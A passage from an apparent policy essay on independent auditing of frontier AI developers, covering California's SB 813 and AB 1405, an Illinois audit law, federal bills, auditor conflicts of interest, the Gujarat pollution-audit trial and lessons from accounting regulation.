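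The division of labour is sensible because it lets the public decide how much risk is acceptable. But the government still has to answer some technical questions. An official who has to decide whether an organisation's tests could detect a dangerous model needs to know a good deal about testing. Competition helps only if that official can tell a thorough applicant from a careless one.

### The laws in California and Illinois

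On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that adopt parts of this design. In July, Illinois had already passed a law that requires audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws, according to MLex (2026), though they would prefer a national standard.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State recognition for expert auditors | A public register of AI auditors | Annual audits of large frontier developers |
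| Date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What is compulsory | Nothing for developers | Registration, for anyone auditing compliance with state law | The audit |
| What the state receives | A yearly report on each recognised auditor's methods | Information about the auditor | A copy of the audit, after the developer's redactions |

SB 813 has California's Government Operations Agency choose independent verification organisations. The bill requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the audited company's control (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so insiders will help write the criteria. A recognised organisation can charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot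 depend on the result.

Developers don't have to use an auditor. An early version of the bill would have given them a strong reason to, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law allows a court to treat an audit only as relevant evidence. That protects victims when an audit is lax, but it also removes much of the demand that Hadfield and Freedman's market depends on.

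AB 1405 is stricter about auditors' conduct. From 2029, nobody can sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets several rules on independence:

- Auditors cannot take a job with financial or business ties that would be likely to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
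- They cannot audit their own work.
- Nobody can audit something that they had a significant part in as the company's employee within the past 12 months.
- Nobody can seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company they audited. The final law lets an auditor start negotiating for a job there within days of finishing the report. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from these rules. The auditor must also describe any gaps in its evidence or access, which is useful, but the law requires it to give the report only to the audited company.

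Auditors register by sending the agency a description of their services and methods, without having to pass a test of skill, and the agency publishes a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The agency still estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is between a third and two-thirds of the entire budget of the federal testing centre.

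California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't require an audit, so the register may matter first for other products. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), another new California law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

The Illinois law goes further for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the company's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor can therefore find that a developer followed its plan without deciding whether the plan is good enough. Someone with experience of auditing large companies could do much of this work without being able to test a model. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks auditors will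 also have to examine whether safeguards work, which would require people who can test models.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the full version, but that no state body has an explicit right to see it.

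### Federal bills

Members of Congress have also proposed audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require outside audits and override some state laws. MLex reported that it had not advanced by September.

Licensing auditors has drawbacks. Few organisations can test frontier models, and a slow approval process could leave developers with nobody to hire. An administration could also use licences to exclude evaluators it disliked. That worry is realistic after Collin Burns lost his job at the testing centre within four days. But without a licence to withdraw, the government has no simple way to remove an evaluator that passes every model it tests.

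### When the audited company pays

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. California forbids payments to auditors that depend on the result, but a developer can still influence its auditor if it can hire a different one next year.

Suppose an auditor has six clients of equal value and would certainly lose one by giving it a bad report. If the government catches a false report, the auditor loses its licence and all six clients. An honest bad report would lose it a sixth of its business, so it can expect to make more money by lying unless the chance of being caught is greater than one in six, or about 17%. A chance of just over 1% would deter an auditor with 100 clients. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so their auditors will depend heavily on each client.

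A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how badly such a system can work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left about half under the usual system and changed several things for the rest:

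- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to some of the factories and measured the pollution again, to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

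Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so lack of expertise was not the main problem. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

A frontier AI auditor may be harder to corrupt than a small pollution auditor. METR, for example, has a public reputation to protect, and Gadinis reports that four developers gave it a month with their unreleased models in the spring of 2026. But another engineer can check a pollution reading. An AI auditor makes many more choices that could favour a client, such as when to stop looking for a jailbreak, and it may be impossible to show that any of them was dishonest.

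The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor examined which company. But developers would choose whether to join the fee scheme, and those with the most to hide might stay out. Neutral assignment would also make less difference than it did in Gujarat if only three organisations in the country could do the work.

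### What accounting did and did not solve

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that AI companies already have most of the internal procedures they need, but that no outsider checks whether the companies follow them. He wants a written standard and a profession of auditors who inspect companies against it. He prefers this to an AI agency because the President would control the agency.

Accounting is his model. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained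 a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

This is good evidence that experts can write rules with an industry's money and still be fairly independent of that industry. But the committee was slow, taking 28 years to reach the 2001 reform. Accountants also had established practices to write down, whereas nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe.

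Good standards don't make auditors honest, either. The United States had a separate accounting standards board from 1973, but the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after Arthur Andersen, which it paid for consulting as well as auditing, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect auditors. Companies still pay the firms that audit them, but those firms now know their work may be examined.

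### The expertise needed to check the checkers

The government would need very different amounts of expertise for the jobs it kept. A clerk can run a register and notice that an auditor used to work for its client. Setting an acceptable level of risk takes economists, doctors and elected politicians as well as people who understand AI. Deciding whether an auditor's methods deserve a licence takes interactional expertise, the ability to question testers competently. Repeating an audit to check it takes contributory expertise, the ability to do the testing.

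The government would save mostly by needing fewer experts. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and private auditors test all 24. A public laboratory that repeated one audit in five would run about five evaluations a year. If it caught every false report among the audits it repeated, the auditor with six clients would face a 20% chance of being caught, which is just enough to deter it. If the laboratory's staff were less skilled and noticed only half of those false reports, the chance would fall to 10%, which is too low to deter the auditor. The laboratory would then have to repeat more than a third of all the audits to deter it.

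An AI audit is in one respect easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can give the second tester an exact copy of the model the auditor examined. The British institute already has people who could do this work, and so does the American testing centre, if its staff stay. Both would need the same access as the private auditor, including versions with the safeguards switched off, and enough computing power to avoid wrongly finding a dangerous model safe.

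They would also need the auditor's full report to know which tests to repeat. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to do certification work, and nobody told it about the simulator test that went wrong. Officials in Illinois could be in a similar position from 2028, because the developer decides what to remove from the audit before they see it.
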